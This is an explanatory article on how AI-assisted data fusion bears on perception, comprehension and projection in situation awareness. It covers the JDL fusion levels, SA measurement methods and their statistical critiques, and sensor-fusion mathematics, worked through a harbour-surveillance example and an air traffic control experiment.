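# How AI-assisted data fusion affects the three levels of situation awareness

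## The three levels of situation awareness and the steps of data fusion

Situation awareness (SA) is a person's perception of the elements in a situation, comprehension of their meaning and projection of their state in the near future. The idea developed in aviation, and researchers now also apply it to industrial process control, anaesthesia and military command. Data fusion systems do some of this work by machine. They combine reports from several sensors or sources into estimates of objects, their relations and their likely effects, and show the operator the result as a fused picture on a display.

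Artificial intelligence has expanded what data fusion systems can do. *Data fusion information group (DFIG) model meets AI+ML* (Blasch, Sullivan and colleagues, 2022) describes uses for it at every step of fusion: reducing raw data, assessing objects and situations and their impact, and steering the process itself through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. A machine can now assemble a picture, interpret it and extrapolate from it before anyone has looked at the screen. To judge which part of a person's awareness gains from this and which part may suffer, we need to distinguish what the machine outputs, what the operator knows while the display is on, and what the operator could work out without it. An accurate forecast on the screen is evidence of the machine's ability but may reveal very little about the operator's awareness.

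Early evidence that situation awareness (SA) matters came from aviation. In *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, a talk to the Royal Aeronautical Society, Mica Endsley, a human factors researcher who later became chief scientist of the US Air Force, cites a 1991 review that found SA problems to be a leading causal factor in 175 military aviation mishaps. Her own 1994 review of major airline accidents from 1989 to 1992 found SA to be a major causal factor in 88% of those that involved human error. Reviewers assigned these causes after the fact, when a missed cue is easy to spot, so the 88% is probably better taken as a sign that SA problems were very common than as a precise measurement. Military buyers also adopted the idea. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023) reports that maintaining or improving SA is a common requirement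 for systems under test, although testers have no single standard way of measuring it.

### Endsley's three levels

Endsley published her definition of situation awareness in 1988 and the full model in 1995. In the definition, a person perceives "the elements in the environment within a volume of time and space" (Level 1), comprehends what they mean (Level 2), and projects "their status in the near future" (Level 3). In her diagram, decision and action follow in separate boxes, and an arrow feeds the effects of action back to the start. The psychologist Christopher Wickens, who endorses the construct, also distinguishes awareness from decision, choice and action in *Situation Awareness* (2015). The distinction matters in practice because an operator can know exactly what is happening and still choose badly.

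In this example, a watch officer uses a radar and a camera to guard a site on the shore of a harbour. A boat is 10 km east and 1 km north of the site, heading due west at 10 m/s, or about 19 knots.

In this example, perception is knowing that there is a boat, where it is, which way it is heading and how fast. Real work involves many more elements. For a combat pilot, Endsley lists the identity, type, location and capabilities of other aircraft, along with fuel, weather, terrain and the settings of the pilot's own equipment. She also lists how much confidence the information deserves. An officer who knows the boat's position, but not whether that figure is accurate to 50 metres or to 500, has missed one of the elements.

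Comprehension relates those elements to one another and to the officer's goal of protecting the site. The boat's present course does not lead to the site, but a turn of only 5.7 degrees to port would point the bow straight at it. An officer who understands this knows that the boat is no immediate danger and that its heading is weak evidence of harmless intent. Someone could read the position, course and speed off the display correctly without realizing either. Human Factors 101's *Situation awareness* observes more generally that a person who understands the situation is better off than one who only reads the data.

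Projection carries the boat forward in time. Put the site at the origin, with distances in metres east and north. The boat's position is then r = (10,000, 1,000) and its velocity is v = (−10, 0) metres per second. If the boat holds its course and speed, it comes closest to the site at time

t\* = −(r · v) / |v|² = 100,000 / 100 = 1,000 seconds,

or 16 minutes 40 seconds from now. Its distance from the site at that moment is |r + v t\*| = 1,000 metres. The officer can reach the same result without vectors, because 10 km at 10 m/s takes 1,000 seconds and the boat stays 1 km north of the line all the way.

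A useful projection also covers what happens if the boat turns. If it turns towards the site now, it has 10.05 km to travel and arrives in 1,005 seconds. If it holds course until it is only 2 km to the east and then turns, it arrives in 1,024 seconds, but the officer has less than four minutes' warning from the turn. Human Factors 101 counts understanding how much time is left before an event as part of situation awareness, and here that time depends mostly on a manoeuvre that no sensor has yet recorded.

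Errors can occur at any of the three levels. *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases*, a study of a hospital incident-reporting system, reproduces Endsley's list of them. Perception fails when data are missing or hard to make out, or when the person does not look, misreads or forgets. Comprehension fails when someone misunderstands how things work or relies too heavily on default values, as the officer would by assuming that any small boat at this hour is a fishing boat. Projection fails because of a missing or incomplete mental model, or because of "over-projection of current trends". The figure of 1,000 seconds and 1 km is open to over-projection because it assumes that the boat never turns.

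### Attention, memory and mental models

Endsley's account of why people interpret the same display so differently starts from limits on attention and working memory. Nobody can take in every element at once, and working memory, where people hold and manipulate what they are thinking about, is small. These limits most affect novices and anyone in a novel situation. A new officer has to hold the boat's position, course and speed in mind, recall the rule for closest approach and do the calculation, all while watching the rest of the harbour.

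Experience compensates for much of this. An experienced officer matches what is on the screen to a stored pattern ("inbound, will pass to the north") and understands it almost immediately. These patterns rest on mental models, which are a person's internal accounts of how something works: how fast such boats can turn, where the ferries run, what a smuggler does when a patrol appears. In Endsley's scheme, a mental model directs attention to the things worth checking and supports comprehension and projection. A person's ability to anticipate therefore depends on knowledge built up over years as well as on the current display. Wickens also emphasizes the difference between working memory and long-term memory, relating it to how quickly the situation changes, and treats projection separately because it is both important and hard.

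Human Factors 101 says that people need not go through the three levels in order. Processing can start from the data, as when a bright new contact catches the officer's eye and changes what seems urgent. It can also start from a goal, which selects a mental model, which in turn determines where the officer looks. Endsley describes a constant alternation between the two. Expectation therefore shapes perception. An officer who expects the evening ferry will look for it in the ferry lane, and may take the first vessel found there to be the ferry. In this case, a projection made ten minutes ago guides what the officer perceives now. Some critics have read the numbered levels as a fixed sequence. In a 2015 reply to critics, *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings*, Endsley attributes the objections to misreadings of the model.

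The levels do depend on one another in a looser way, because a mistake about the present usually makes the forecast less accurate. If the display shows the boat's course one degree too far towards the site, the computed miss distance falls from 1,000 metres to about 825. With an error of 5.7 degrees, the forecast shows the boat hitting the site when it will actually pass clear.

### The JDL model of data fusion

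Engineers developed their own set of levels separately. In the late 1980s, a data fusion group under the Joint Directors of Laboratories (JDL), a US Department of Defense body, drew up a model to standardize the vocabulary of what was then a new field. Five people who shaped the model, including Alan Steinberg and James Llinas, recount its history in a 2023 article in *Perspectives on Information Fusion*, a magazine of the International Society of Information Fusion (ISIF). They are relaxed about the model's authority and say of its origin, "We made it up." Their article now defines data fusion as "the process of combining data to estimate entity states". An entity can be almost anything, such as a radar pulse, a boat, a convoy or a plan of attack.

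Fusion level 0, signal or feature assessment, calibrates and filters raw measurements. A radar receives echoes from waves as well as hulls, so a detection routine has to raise its threshold when the sea is rough, or false alarms will overwhelm the later steps. The original model grouped this work under preprocessing, and Steinberg, Christopher Bowman and Franklin White made it a separate level in a revision of the late 1990s.

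Fusion level 1, object assessment, estimates the state of each individual object. The first step is association, which means deciding which sensor reports come from the same object. When the radar detects an echo at a range of 10.05 km and the camera detects a shape on a bearing of 084 degrees, the system must decide whether these come from one boat or two. If it decides on one, it combines the reports into a track, an estimate of the boat's identity, position and motion that it updates with each new report.

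Fusion level 2, situation assessment, estimates relations, such as whether the boat is in a shipping lane or a second boat is keeping station behind it. Steinberg, in *A Model for Situation and Threat Assessment*, gives scene understanding and the analysis of force structure as typical applications. Passmore, in *Reclassifying Fusion*, a survey of the field's terminology, explains that individual objects usually have continuous states with comparatively few dimensions, whereas estimating relations is a combinatorial problem of determining which entities are related and how. For example, twenty vessels have twenty positions to estimate but 190 possible pairings, and far more ways to be sorted into groups.

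Fusion level 3 is impact assessment. It was originally called threat refinement, but the revisers broadened the name because it made little sense for applications such as hospitals or cars. This step estimates courses of action and their outcomes, for example that the boat could reach the site before a patrol launch could intercept it. The ISIF article describes the estimation as "predictive or forensic", so this level also covers reconstructing what led to an event.

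Process refinement, fusion level 4, concerns the system itself. In the early model, it meant adjusting the collection and processing of data to suit the mission, as when the system points the camera at a doubtful radar contact. Steinberg and his co-authors now prefer a narrower version, system assessment, in which the system estimates how well its own sensors and trackers are working. They treat moving the camera as control, which belongs to resource management.

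The early model had no numbered level for the operator, and its diagram put a human-computer interface at the edge. In 2002 Erik Blasch and Susan Plano proposed a fusion level 5, user refinement. They argued that the model should include how people decide how far to trust the fused output, divide their attention over it, manage their own workload and build awareness from it. In a handbook chapter, *Revisions to the JDL Data Fusion Model*, Steinberg and Bowman recommend definitions for fusion levels 0 to 4 but discuss user refinement under extensions and variants. A later version of the model added a sixth level for managing the mission.

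Like Endsley's levels, the JDL levels need not be carried out in numerical order. The early JDL diagram connects them by a bus, a shared channel through which any process can pass data to any other. Information often passes from higher levels to lower ones. For example, knowing that a vessel belongs to a convoy helps a tracker predict its next position. Machine learning loosens the order further, since a trained system may infer a situation from measurements without first producing tracks. Passmore, who catalogued 1,647 fusion methods, counts at least ten naming schemes in use at the same time and reports that "Level 2" can mean situation assessment, feature fusion or decision fusion, depending on the writer. Since Endsley also uses "Level 2" for comprehension, readers can infer very little from the number alone.

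### The stages of automation

A third scheme describes how work passes from people to machines. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens (2000), divides the work into four stages based loosely on how people process information.

Information acquisition covers sensing and registering data, including pointing the sensors and highlighting or filtering their output. Information analysis covers inference from the data, such as combining several readings into one value or extrapolating a trend. In decision selection, the machine proposes or picks a course of action, such as sending the patrol launch, hailing the boat by radio, or waiting. Action implementation means carrying out the choice.

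A designer can automate each stage a little or a lot, independently of the others. A harbour system might do all of the analysis and leave every decision to the officer, or it might recommend a response and send the launch unless the officer objects within thirty seconds. The degree of automation is how much the machine does overall. It rises when later stages are automated and when the machine has more authority within a stage. Its effects on people have to be determined by experiment.

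Endsley has her own scheme, which is easy to confuse with this one. It divides work into monitoring, generating options, selecting and implementing, and lists ten arrangements from manual control to full automation. It has no separate role for analysis, so a machine that interprets a scene does not clearly fit. Interpretation is the main purpose of data fusion, so the scheme of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens is more useful here.

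### Where the schemes match and where they do not

Passmore describes a reference model by John Salerno that joins the JDL levels to Endsley's and adds a further level, resolution, for determining what to do. A rough alignment follows.

| In the person (Endsley) | Nearest fusion level (JDL) | Nearest stage of automation | In the harbour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perception | 0, signal assessment; 1, object assessment | Information acquisition; information analysis where the machine merges reports | A boat, 10 km east and 1 km north, heading west at 10 m/s |
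| Comprehension | 2, situation assessment | Information analysis | Its course misses the site, but only by 5.7 degrees |
| Projection | 3, impact assessment; also short-term prediction in 1 | Information analysis | Closest approach of 1 km in 1,000 seconds, unless it turns |
| No level: decision follows awareness | None: management, not estimation | Decision selection | Send the patrol launch or wait |
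| No level: action follows decision | None | Action implementation | The launch leaves the quay |
| No level | 4, process refinement | Information acquisition, where the system redirects sensors | The camera swings towards the boat |
| All three levels, plus trust and workload | 5, user refinement | None | The officer doubts the track and checks it |

The largest mismatch applies to every row of the table. Endsley's column describes the state of a person, while the JDL column describes kinds of estimate that, in practice, a machine usually produces. A system can complete an excellent impact assessment while the officer is on the telephone, leaving the officer's projection no better than before. The fusion levels also do not specify who does the work. According to the ISIF article, people can perform any of the functions inside data fusion. For example, an officer with binoculars and a chart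 is doing object and situation assessment by hand.

*Situational Awareness* (2022), a review from Kansas State University and the US Air Force Research Laboratory, usefully reserves "assessment" for the machine, "awareness" for the user and "understanding" for the two working as a team. Its diagram separates these roles less clearly. Fused data flow into a core of perception, comprehension and projection, and AI sits inside that core, helping operators to comprehend and project. How well they do so depends on the robustness of the AI models and on the operators' ability, experience and training. This is a fair description of a working team, but it makes it hard to tell whether the AI or the operators made a correct projection.

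Endsley's diagram of the sources of awareness is more useful on this point. It shows information passing from the world to the system, then to the interface, and then to the person, who also gets information from direct observation and other people. Information can be lost at each step. The fusion engine may hold two competing hypotheses about the boat while the display shows only one, or the display may show both while the officer takes in only one. Improving the engine can reduce only the losses that happen inside it.

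Forecasting is the hardest function to match across the schemes. Endsley gives it its own level, but the JDL model spreads it across levels. A tracker routinely predicts each object's next position so that it can recognise the next report, and this is object assessment. Extending the boat's track for 1,000 seconds is the same operation run for longer, but working out whether the boat could beat the launch to the site is impact assessment. The stage scheme puts both under information analysis, along with merging the radar and camera reports and judging what the boat's position means. If automated "information analysis" improved performance in an experiment, it may therefore have helped perception, comprehension or projection, and readers can't tell which from the label.

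An officer who reads a machine's displayed forecast, such as "closest approach 1 km, 16 min 40 s", has perceived a number and now knows something about the future. Asked where the boat will be in 1,000 seconds, this officer gives the same answer as a colleague who worked it out from the range and speed, which is an unaided projection. A test of awareness that stops at that question scores the two the same. But if the boat turns and the display freezes, the colleague can use the range, speed and method to make a new projection from the new heading, while the officer who only read the display has a forecast based on the old heading.

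## How the three levels are measured

Researchers cannot directly observe what a watch officer knows, and the officer's results are a poor guide to it. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which pilots had better situation awareness in a new fighter aircraft but still flew disappointing missions, partly because they had not yet adapted their tactics. An officer can also lose track of a boat and still have a quiet watch because the boat was harmless.

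*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) covers 14 systematic reviews of at least 477 studies and identifies 38 tools for measuring awareness. Some rely on trained observers, who can judge only behaviour. Others record eye movements, which show where a person looks and so mainly measure perception. Researchers mostly assess understanding and anticipation by asking people questions.

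### Freezing the simulation

The best-tested method is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). While the officer works in a simulator, the experimenter freezes the scenario at a moment the officer cannot predict, blanks the screens and asks questions about the situation at that instant. The scenario then resumes, and the experimenter marks the answers against the simulator's record or the answers of experts who had full knowledge of the situation. Maritime trainers use the same method, and Seaways' *Bridging the gap* describes how they use the scores to follow a trainee's progress and find gaps.

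Writing the questions takes a lot of work. Green and colleagues describe the usual preparation, goal-directed task analysis, in which analysts interview experts, break the job down into goals and decisions, and list what the operator needs to perceive, understand and foresee for each decision. Suppose the experimenter freezes the harbour when the boat is 10 km east and 1 km north of the site. One question for each level might be:

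- Perception: What are the heading and speed of the vessel to the east? (Due west, 10 m/s.)
- Comprehension: How large a turn would point it at the site? (About 6 degrees to port.)
- Projection: If it holds its course and speed, when will it be closest to the site, and how far away? (In about 17 minutes, at 1 km.)

Because the last question includes an "if", an officer who extrapolated perfectly keeps the mark even when the boat turns after the freeze. The question tests extrapolation but not whether the officer has considered a turn. A second projection question could ask how long the boat would take to arrive if it turned towards the site now.

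Moens and colleagues recommend waiting at least three minutes before the first freeze, spacing freezes three to six minutes apart, and asking roughly 10 to 15 questions in no more than two minutes. They also advise against combining scores across levels. This matters for data fusion because a combined score could stay the same while perception improved and projection got worse. Researchers have scored the levels separately in fields such as air traffic control.

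### Live questions and self-ratings

In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the scenario keeps running and the display stays on. The experimenter, or an actor playing a colleague, asks one question at a time and records the accuracy of the answer and the time it takes. Officers should reply at once if they already know the answer, or soon after if they know where to look. They may put a question off until it is convenient, so a disproportionate share of the answers comes from quiet moments. Moens and colleagues report that SPAM scores also correlate with workload.

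In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), operators rate themselves after the task. They give ten ratings from 1 to 7: three for their understanding of the situation (U), three for the demands on their attention (D) and four for the attention they had available (S). The score is

SART = U − (D − S),

which can run from −14 to 46. None of the ratings requires the officer to know where the boat is. If a new forecasting display makes the watch feel easier and the demand ratings fall by six points in total, the SART score rises by six, even if the officer has learned nothing more about the harbour. Green and colleagues note the frequent criticism that SART largely measures mental workload.

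### What the reviews found

SAGAT has the strongest record of the three. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) compared it with SPAM on tests that included sensitivity, which is how often each tool detected a difference that theory predicted, such as one between experts and novices. According to Moens and colleagues, SAGAT detected the difference in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 studies that followed the procedure properly. The figure for SPAM was 64%.

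These percentages probably make both tools look better than they are. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, object that Endsley counted a study as a success if at least one of its results was statistically significant. If a study runs three independent tests, one for each level, at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Moens and colleagues found evidence for SAGAT's validity only in Endsley's own reviews, although those reviews cover more than 200 studies by many researchers.

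Endsley's estimates of how well awareness predicts performance have the same problem. Her average correlation was 0.46 for SAGAT and 0.41 for SPAM, but she left out every result that was not at least marginally significant. When Bakdash and colleagues took 38 of her papers and included all the results those papers reported in detail, the overall correlation was 0.29. In 2022 Bakdash and a partly different team published a larger meta-analysis of 678 results from 77 papers. The mean correlation was 0.26, which corresponds to about 7% of the variance in performance, and the plausible range for a single result ran from −0.15 to 0.60. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which pools 87 studies, also reports a moderate positive association. Buyers therefore can't assume that a display which raises awareness scores will make the harbour safer. The low correlations are a weaker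 reason to doubt that the questions measure what people know, since performance also depends on decisions, skill and luck.

*Situation Awareness Measures for Simulated Submarine Track Management* (Loft, Bowden and colleagues, 2015) tested SAGAT and SPAM on work much like the harbour officer's. Participants followed contacts on two displays, one tactical and another showing the contacts' sonar bearing history. Both tools predicted performance even after the researchers controlled for self-rated awareness and workload, but only SAGAT did so on all three tasks. Knowledge of past information predicted performance better than knowledge of current or future information. This may be specific to the job, which required tracking what contacts had done over time. In the swarm study by Wattearachchi and colleagues, where 31 people helped 20 simulated robots find a target and avoid hazards, perception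 and projection mattered most.

Reviewers disagree about how much the questions disturb the work. Loft and colleagues found that SAGAT marginally raised workload without hurting performance, and that SPAM was not disruptive. Among the studies that Moens and colleagues summarize, 6 of 15 found that SPAM harmed performance or workload, but none of 11 found that SAGAT did. These results don't show whether the questions change awareness itself. For example, an officer who has just answered a question about the boat's heading may watch the heading more closely afterwards.

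Self-ratings have the weakest support. Endsley's 2020 meta-analysis of objective and subjective awareness found that SART scores mostly did not correlate significantly with SAGAT or SPAM scores. According to Moens and colleagues, she explains this by saying that people are rating their confidence and workload, and that a good outcome can also affect the ratings. In the swarm study, however, objective and subjective scores did correlate. Self-ratings are still useful for detecting overconfidence when compared with how much officers get right. They are a poor measure of skill loss, because a reliable forecast could make officers more confident while they get worse at managing without it.

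### Reading a forecast and forming one

A displayed forecast makes answers under both SPAM and SAGAT hard to interpret, because it gives the officer the answer. Under SPAM, the officer can read the forecast off the screen, so a quick, correct reply shows only that the officer can find it. Under SAGAT, the screen is blank, so a correct reply may show only that the officer remembers the figure. A wrong reply may come from an officer who could have worked out the answer but forgot the figure, since officers have little reason to memorize a number that is normally on screen.

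To test unaided projection, the experimenter must remove the forecast but leave the tracks visible. Suppose the forecast is removed 400 seconds later, when the boat is 6 km east and still 1 km north. The boat then turns straight towards the site and speeds up to 15 m/s, and the experimenter asks when it will arrive. It has 6.08 km to travel, so it will arrive in about 405 seconds, or just under seven minutes. An officer still relying on the last forecast will answer ten minutes.

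The designs would give very different results if the officer's own ability to anticipate had eroded:

| Design | What a good score can show | Likely result if anticipation has eroded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SPAM with the forecast on screen | The officer can find and read the forecast | Fast, correct answers and no sign of a problem |
| SAGAT with the forecast on screen until the freeze | The officer remembers the forecast or has formed a projection | Correct answers if the officer read the forecast recently |
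| SART after the watch | The officer feels informed and not overloaded | A high rating, perhaps higher than before the forecast was available |
| Questions with the forecast withdrawn and the tracks visible | The officer can form a projection | Slower or less accurate answers than those of comparable officers who never relied on the forecast |

The last design needs a comparison, either with similar officers who have worked without the forecast or with the same officers before they began using it. Otherwise a low score could mean only that the problem is hard. If researchers withdraw the forecast mid-watch, officers may do badly because they had stopped following the boat, even though their skill is intact. Starting a new scenario without the forecast, and giving officers time to build up a picture of the situation, largely rules out this explanation.

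Testing people only while the aid is working does not measure how they perform when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe a "lumberjack effect", in which a higher degree of automation improves performance while the automation works and worsens it when the automation fails. Other researchers dispute how far this holds in complex real settings.

### Whether the levels can be separated

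Some researchers doubt that perception, comprehension and projection are distinct enough to score separately. One critic whom Moens and colleagues quote calls SA "just a label for a variety of cognitive processing activities". A rival account, the perceptual cycle model, describes a loop in which people's expectations guide what they look for, and what they find revises those expectations. This makes it hard to separate perceiving a boat from anticipating what it will do.

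The ecological objection goes further. *Situation Awareness: Context Matters!* (2015), a commentary on Endsley, contrasts a view that focuses on structures in the mind with one that treats the mind as a means of adapting to the demands of a situation. On the second view, questioning an officer in front of a blank screen would miss much of what matters in the interaction between the officer and the harbour. Distributed accounts, which *Distributed situation awareness in dynamic systems* (Stanton, Stewart and colleagues, 2006) helped to develop, place awareness in the whole system of people, tools and interfaces.

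In her 2015 reply to critics, Endsley also reviews the distributed and situated accounts and treats the objections to her model as misunderstandings. Even if she is right, empirical evidence is missing. Moens and colleagues found none on the structural validity of SAGAT or the other question-based tools, meaning whether the answers group together as a three-level theory predicts. SAGAT's popularity doesn't supply that evidence because, as Salmon points out in *Measuring Situation Awareness in Complex Systems*, most measures follow a particular model, and SAGAT follows Endsley's.

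It still makes sense to distinguish the levels by the questions an operator can answer. The boat's current heading and its position in ten minutes are different facts, whatever mental process the operator uses to work them out. A fall in projection scores doesn't by itself show that a separate ability to project has weakened, because the officer may have misread the heading and then extrapolated from it correctly. Experimenters can check this by calculating where the boat would go on the heading and speed the officer reported. If the officer's projection matches that calculation, the mistake was one of perception.

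On the distributed view, awareness belongs to the officer and the display together, so reading a forecast off the screen is a good way for the system to anticipate, and nothing is lost as long as the screen works. This is a sensible way to judge ordinary watches. But when the display freezes, the officer may be the only part of the system that can still anticipate, so it matters what the officer can do alone.

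### Projection scores in small studies

Even a well-designed test can miss a real loss of anticipation if few people take part. The 38 papers that Bakdash and colleagues re-examined had a median sample of 24 people. They calculate that a study of that size has only a 41% chance of finding a significant result when the true correlation is 0.29. In their example, a result with p = 0.11, which many readers would take to mean "no effect", corresponds to a correlation of 0.33 in a sample of 24, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.65.

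Scores for a single level are especially noisy because each is based on only a few questions. Suppose 12 officers are used to a forecasting display and 12 are not, and each answers 12 projection questions with the forecast turned off. If each officer has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly, chance variation gives an officer's score a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. The difference between the two groups then has a 95% margin of error of about 11 points, and differences in ability would widen it. The study would probably fail to detect a drop from 70% to 60% correct caused by reliance on the display.

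When a study finds a significant fall in comprehension but not in projection, researchers still have to test the difference between the two falls directly to show that automation harmed comprehension more. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* shows why with two groups of 20 people, in which almost identical correlations can land on opposite sides of the significance threshold. Researchers who want to show that projection did not suffer need a confidence interval that rules out any loss large enough to matter on a real watch.

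## What fusion does to perception

Data fusion can probably help most with perception, because that is where people most often go wrong. In *Sources of Situation Awareness Errors in Aviation* (1996), Jones and Endsley traced 76% of pilots' situation awareness errors to perception and the rest to comprehension and projection. The split partly reflects how errors were counted, since a pilot who never noticed another aircraft could not misjudge what it would do.

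Fusion could not prevent all of that 76%. A second sensor can help when data are missing or hard to make out. But a better track does not help an officer who is looking elsewhere, and a busy display can make that more likely.

### Detection and association

Fusion begins with detection. The harbour radar divides the water into small cells of range and bearing and reports a contact wherever the echo exceeds a threshold. If each sweep covers 100,000 cells and noise alone crosses the threshold in one in 10,000, the officer sees ten false contacts per sweep. Raising the threshold so that noise crosses it in one cell in a million cuts this to one every ten sweeps.

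Raising the threshold also makes the radar miss real boats more often. If a small boat's echo fluctuates from sweep to sweep and averages 20 times the power of the noise, a standard model of such echoes gives a detection rate of about 64% of sweeps at the lower threshold and 52% at the higher one. Trackers usually need several detections to start a track, so a faint boat may appear late or not at all. An officer using the filtered display can't tell an empty stretch of water from one with a boat below the threshold. On the raw radar picture, the same officer might have noticed a faint speck that kept reappearing a little further west.

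The system then matches each report to a track. It predicts each vessel's current position and accepts a report only if it falls close enough to that prediction, within a region called a gate. The drones in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026) make this check before they combine their estimates of an obstacle at sea.

Gates are often wide. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 95 m for the predicted position and 100 m for a new radar report. The difference between the two positions then has a standard deviation of √(95² + 100²), or about 138 m, so a gate of three standard deviations extends a little over 400 m on either side of the prediction.

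Two boats 200 m apart would therefore fit inside the same gate. The system may merge them into one track, so the officer sees one boat instead of two. Or it may keep two tracks and swap them as the boats pass each other. If one is the evening ferry and the other is an unknown launch, both symbols are still in the right places afterwards, but the launch is labelled as the ferry and the ferry as the unknown launch.

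### Combining two estimates

Once the system has decided that two reports describe the same boat, it combines them. Abu Bakr and Lee (2017), in *Distributed Multisensor Data Fusion under Unknown Correlation and Data Inconsistency*, give the rule for independent estimates. For a single quantity, such as the boat's distance, it is

1/σ² = Σ 1/σᵢ²,

where σᵢ is the error of sensor i and σ is the error of the combined estimate. Each sensor's reading gets a weight proportional to 1/σᵢ², so a sensor with three times the error counts for a ninth as much.

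Suppose the camera estimates the boat's distance with an error of 300 m and the radar with an error of 100 m. Then

1/σ² = 1/300² + 1/100² = 10/90,000,

and σ is about 95 m. If the camera puts the boat at 10,300 m and the radar puts it at 10,000 m, the camera gets a tenth of the weight and the fused distance is 10,030 m.

That is a small gain over the radar's 100 m. Fusion helps far more when the sensors are weak in different directions. Suppose instead that the radar is accurate to 20 m in range but only to 200 m across the line of sight, while the camera is accurate to 200 m in range and 20 m across. Applying the rule to each direction gives an error of just under 20 m in both. Neither sensor could locate the boat that well alone, and an officer comparing the two screens by eye would struggle to match that accuracy.

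### Counting one report twice

The rule assumes that the sensors' errors are independent. Abu Bakr and Lee explain how this fails when separate stations process their own data and exchange the results. The same information can reach the fusion centre by several routes, or travel round a loop and come back looking new. For example, the harbour radar might send its report to a patrol launch, whose computer turns it into a track and sends that track back to the harbour. If the harbour system treats the track as a third source, it counts the radar twice:

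1/σ² = 1/300² + 2/100² = 19/90,000.

The system now states an error of about 69 m. The camera's weight has fallen to 1/19 and the radar's has risen to 18/19, so the true error is

√[(1/19)² × 300² + (18/19)² × 100²] ≈ 96 m.

The fused position is hardly any worse than before. What has gone wrong is the stated accuracy, and it gets steadily worse as the report circulates:

| Times the radar report counts | Stated error | True error | Chance that the boat is inside the stated 95% range |
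| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 95 m | 95 m | 95% |
| 2 | 69 m | 96 m | 84% |
| 5 | 44 m | 98 m | 62% |
| 10 | 31 m | 99 m | 47% |

An officer who reads the boat's position from this display gets it about as accurately as before but is badly misled about how far to trust it, and judging that is also part of perception. Overconfidence also affects how the system associates reports with tracks. It narrows the gates, so the system may reject a genuine report of the boat and start a second track for it.

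Forsling, Noack and Hendeby (2024), in *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection*, use the term "naïve fusion" for applying the independent rule to estimates that are correlated. In a large network, they point out, it quickly becomes impossible to keep track of which sensor supplied what. The remedy they discuss, covariance intersection, changes the rule to

1/σ² = ω/σ₁² + (1 − ω)/σ₂²,

with ω between 0 and 1. Because the weights add up to one, combining a report with a copy of itself leaves the stated error unchanged. The method never understates the error, whatever the correlation, as long as neither input understates its own.

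This safety reduces accuracy somewhat. With a single quantity, the method keeps the better estimate, so the officer gets the radar's 100 m and the camera adds nothing. In the example where the sensors are weak in different directions, its stated error is about 28 m in each direction, which is higher than the 20 m under the independent rule but still much lower than 200 m.

The maritime drones use covariance intersection for this reason. Their errors can also be correlated even when no report has been copied. Each drone's tracker assumes the target moves at constant velocity, so if the boat turns, all the trackers will tend to lag behind it in the same direction. Three drones that agree may therefore all be wrong, but an officer who sees them agree would naturally treat the position as well confirmed.

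### Disagreement behind a single symbol

In the rule for combining estimates, the stated error depends on how accurate each sensor normally is, not on how far apart their readings are. If the radar puts the boat at 10,000 m and the camera puts it at 11,500 m, the fused distance is 10,150 m and the stated error is still 95 m.

Yet with errors of 100 m and 300 m, the difference between the two readings should have a standard deviation of about 316 m. The gap of 1,500 m is nearly five times that, so almost certainly either one sensor is faulty or the two are detecting different boats. An officer with separate radar and camera displays would have a good chance of noticing the discrepancy. A single symbol at 10,150 m hides it, and there may be no boat at that distance.

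A gate should catch a gap this large, but smaller or slower faults can get through. Abu Bakr and Lee list sensor glitches, brief spikes, permanent failures and faults that develop gradually, and warn that fusing faulty data with good data can produce severely inaccurate results. They group the defences into three kinds: checking each reading against a mathematical model of the process, comparing several sensors and discarding the odd one out, and enlarging the stated error until it covers all the conflicting readings. Discarding the odd one out works poorly with only a radar and a camera, because there is no majority when two sensors disagree. Enlarging the error helps the officer's perception most, because a large uncertainty ellipse on the screen is at least a sign that something is wrong.

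### Perry, Segall and Kaber's air traffic experiment

These calculations describe what the machine puts on the screen. Whether people perceive more as a result is a question for experiments. Perry, Segall and Kaber (2005), in *Measurement of Situation Awareness Effects of Adaptive Automation of Air Traffic Control*, compared different kinds of machine help and scored the three levels of awareness separately. Eight participants directed simulated aircraft to two airports, each with two runways. They could slow an aircraft, hold it, or change its runway or airport to prevent conflicts. Each participant completed two trials in each of five modes:

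- **Manual:** no help.
- **Information acquisition:** a line swept round the radar screen. As it passed an aircraft, the display showed that aircraft's route, speed, destination airport and runway for two seconds.
- **Information analysis:** a table listed every aircraft's call sign, destination, runway, speed and distance from the airport, and a final column named the aircraft it was in conflict with.
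- **Decision making:** the display warned of conflicts and recommended which aircraft to redirect and how.
- **Action implementation:** a simulated control tower took over all aircraft within 20 nautical miles of the centre of the screen and prevented conflicts among them.

Participants also had to keep a moving pointer within limits on a gauge. The computer switched the help on when they did badly at this, which served as a sign of high workload, and switched it off again when they did well.

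Each trial had about 30 minutes of simulated traffic and 20 minutes of questions. The experimenters froze the simulation three times per trial and asked nine questions each time, three for each level of awareness. Participants answered all nine questions for each of the three aircraft that mattered most at that moment, such as those in conflict. This gave 27 answers per level in each trial, many more than most studies of this kind collect.

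Perception scores differed significantly between the modes (F(4,227) = 3.78, p = 0.005) and were higher with information acquisition than in any of the other four modes, including manual control. The total score for all three levels also differed (F(4,227) = 2.7, p = 0.032), but on that measure information acquisition significantly outperformed only action implementation.

The p-values are probably too small. Eight people each completed ten trials with three freezes per trial, for a total of 240 freezes. The figure of 227 suggests that the analysis adjusted for differences between participants but otherwise treated the freezes as separate observations. However, each person contributed 30 freezes, and a person's answers within a trial tend to resemble each other. Treating them as separate overstates the evidence, as counting the radar twice does, though to a lesser degree.

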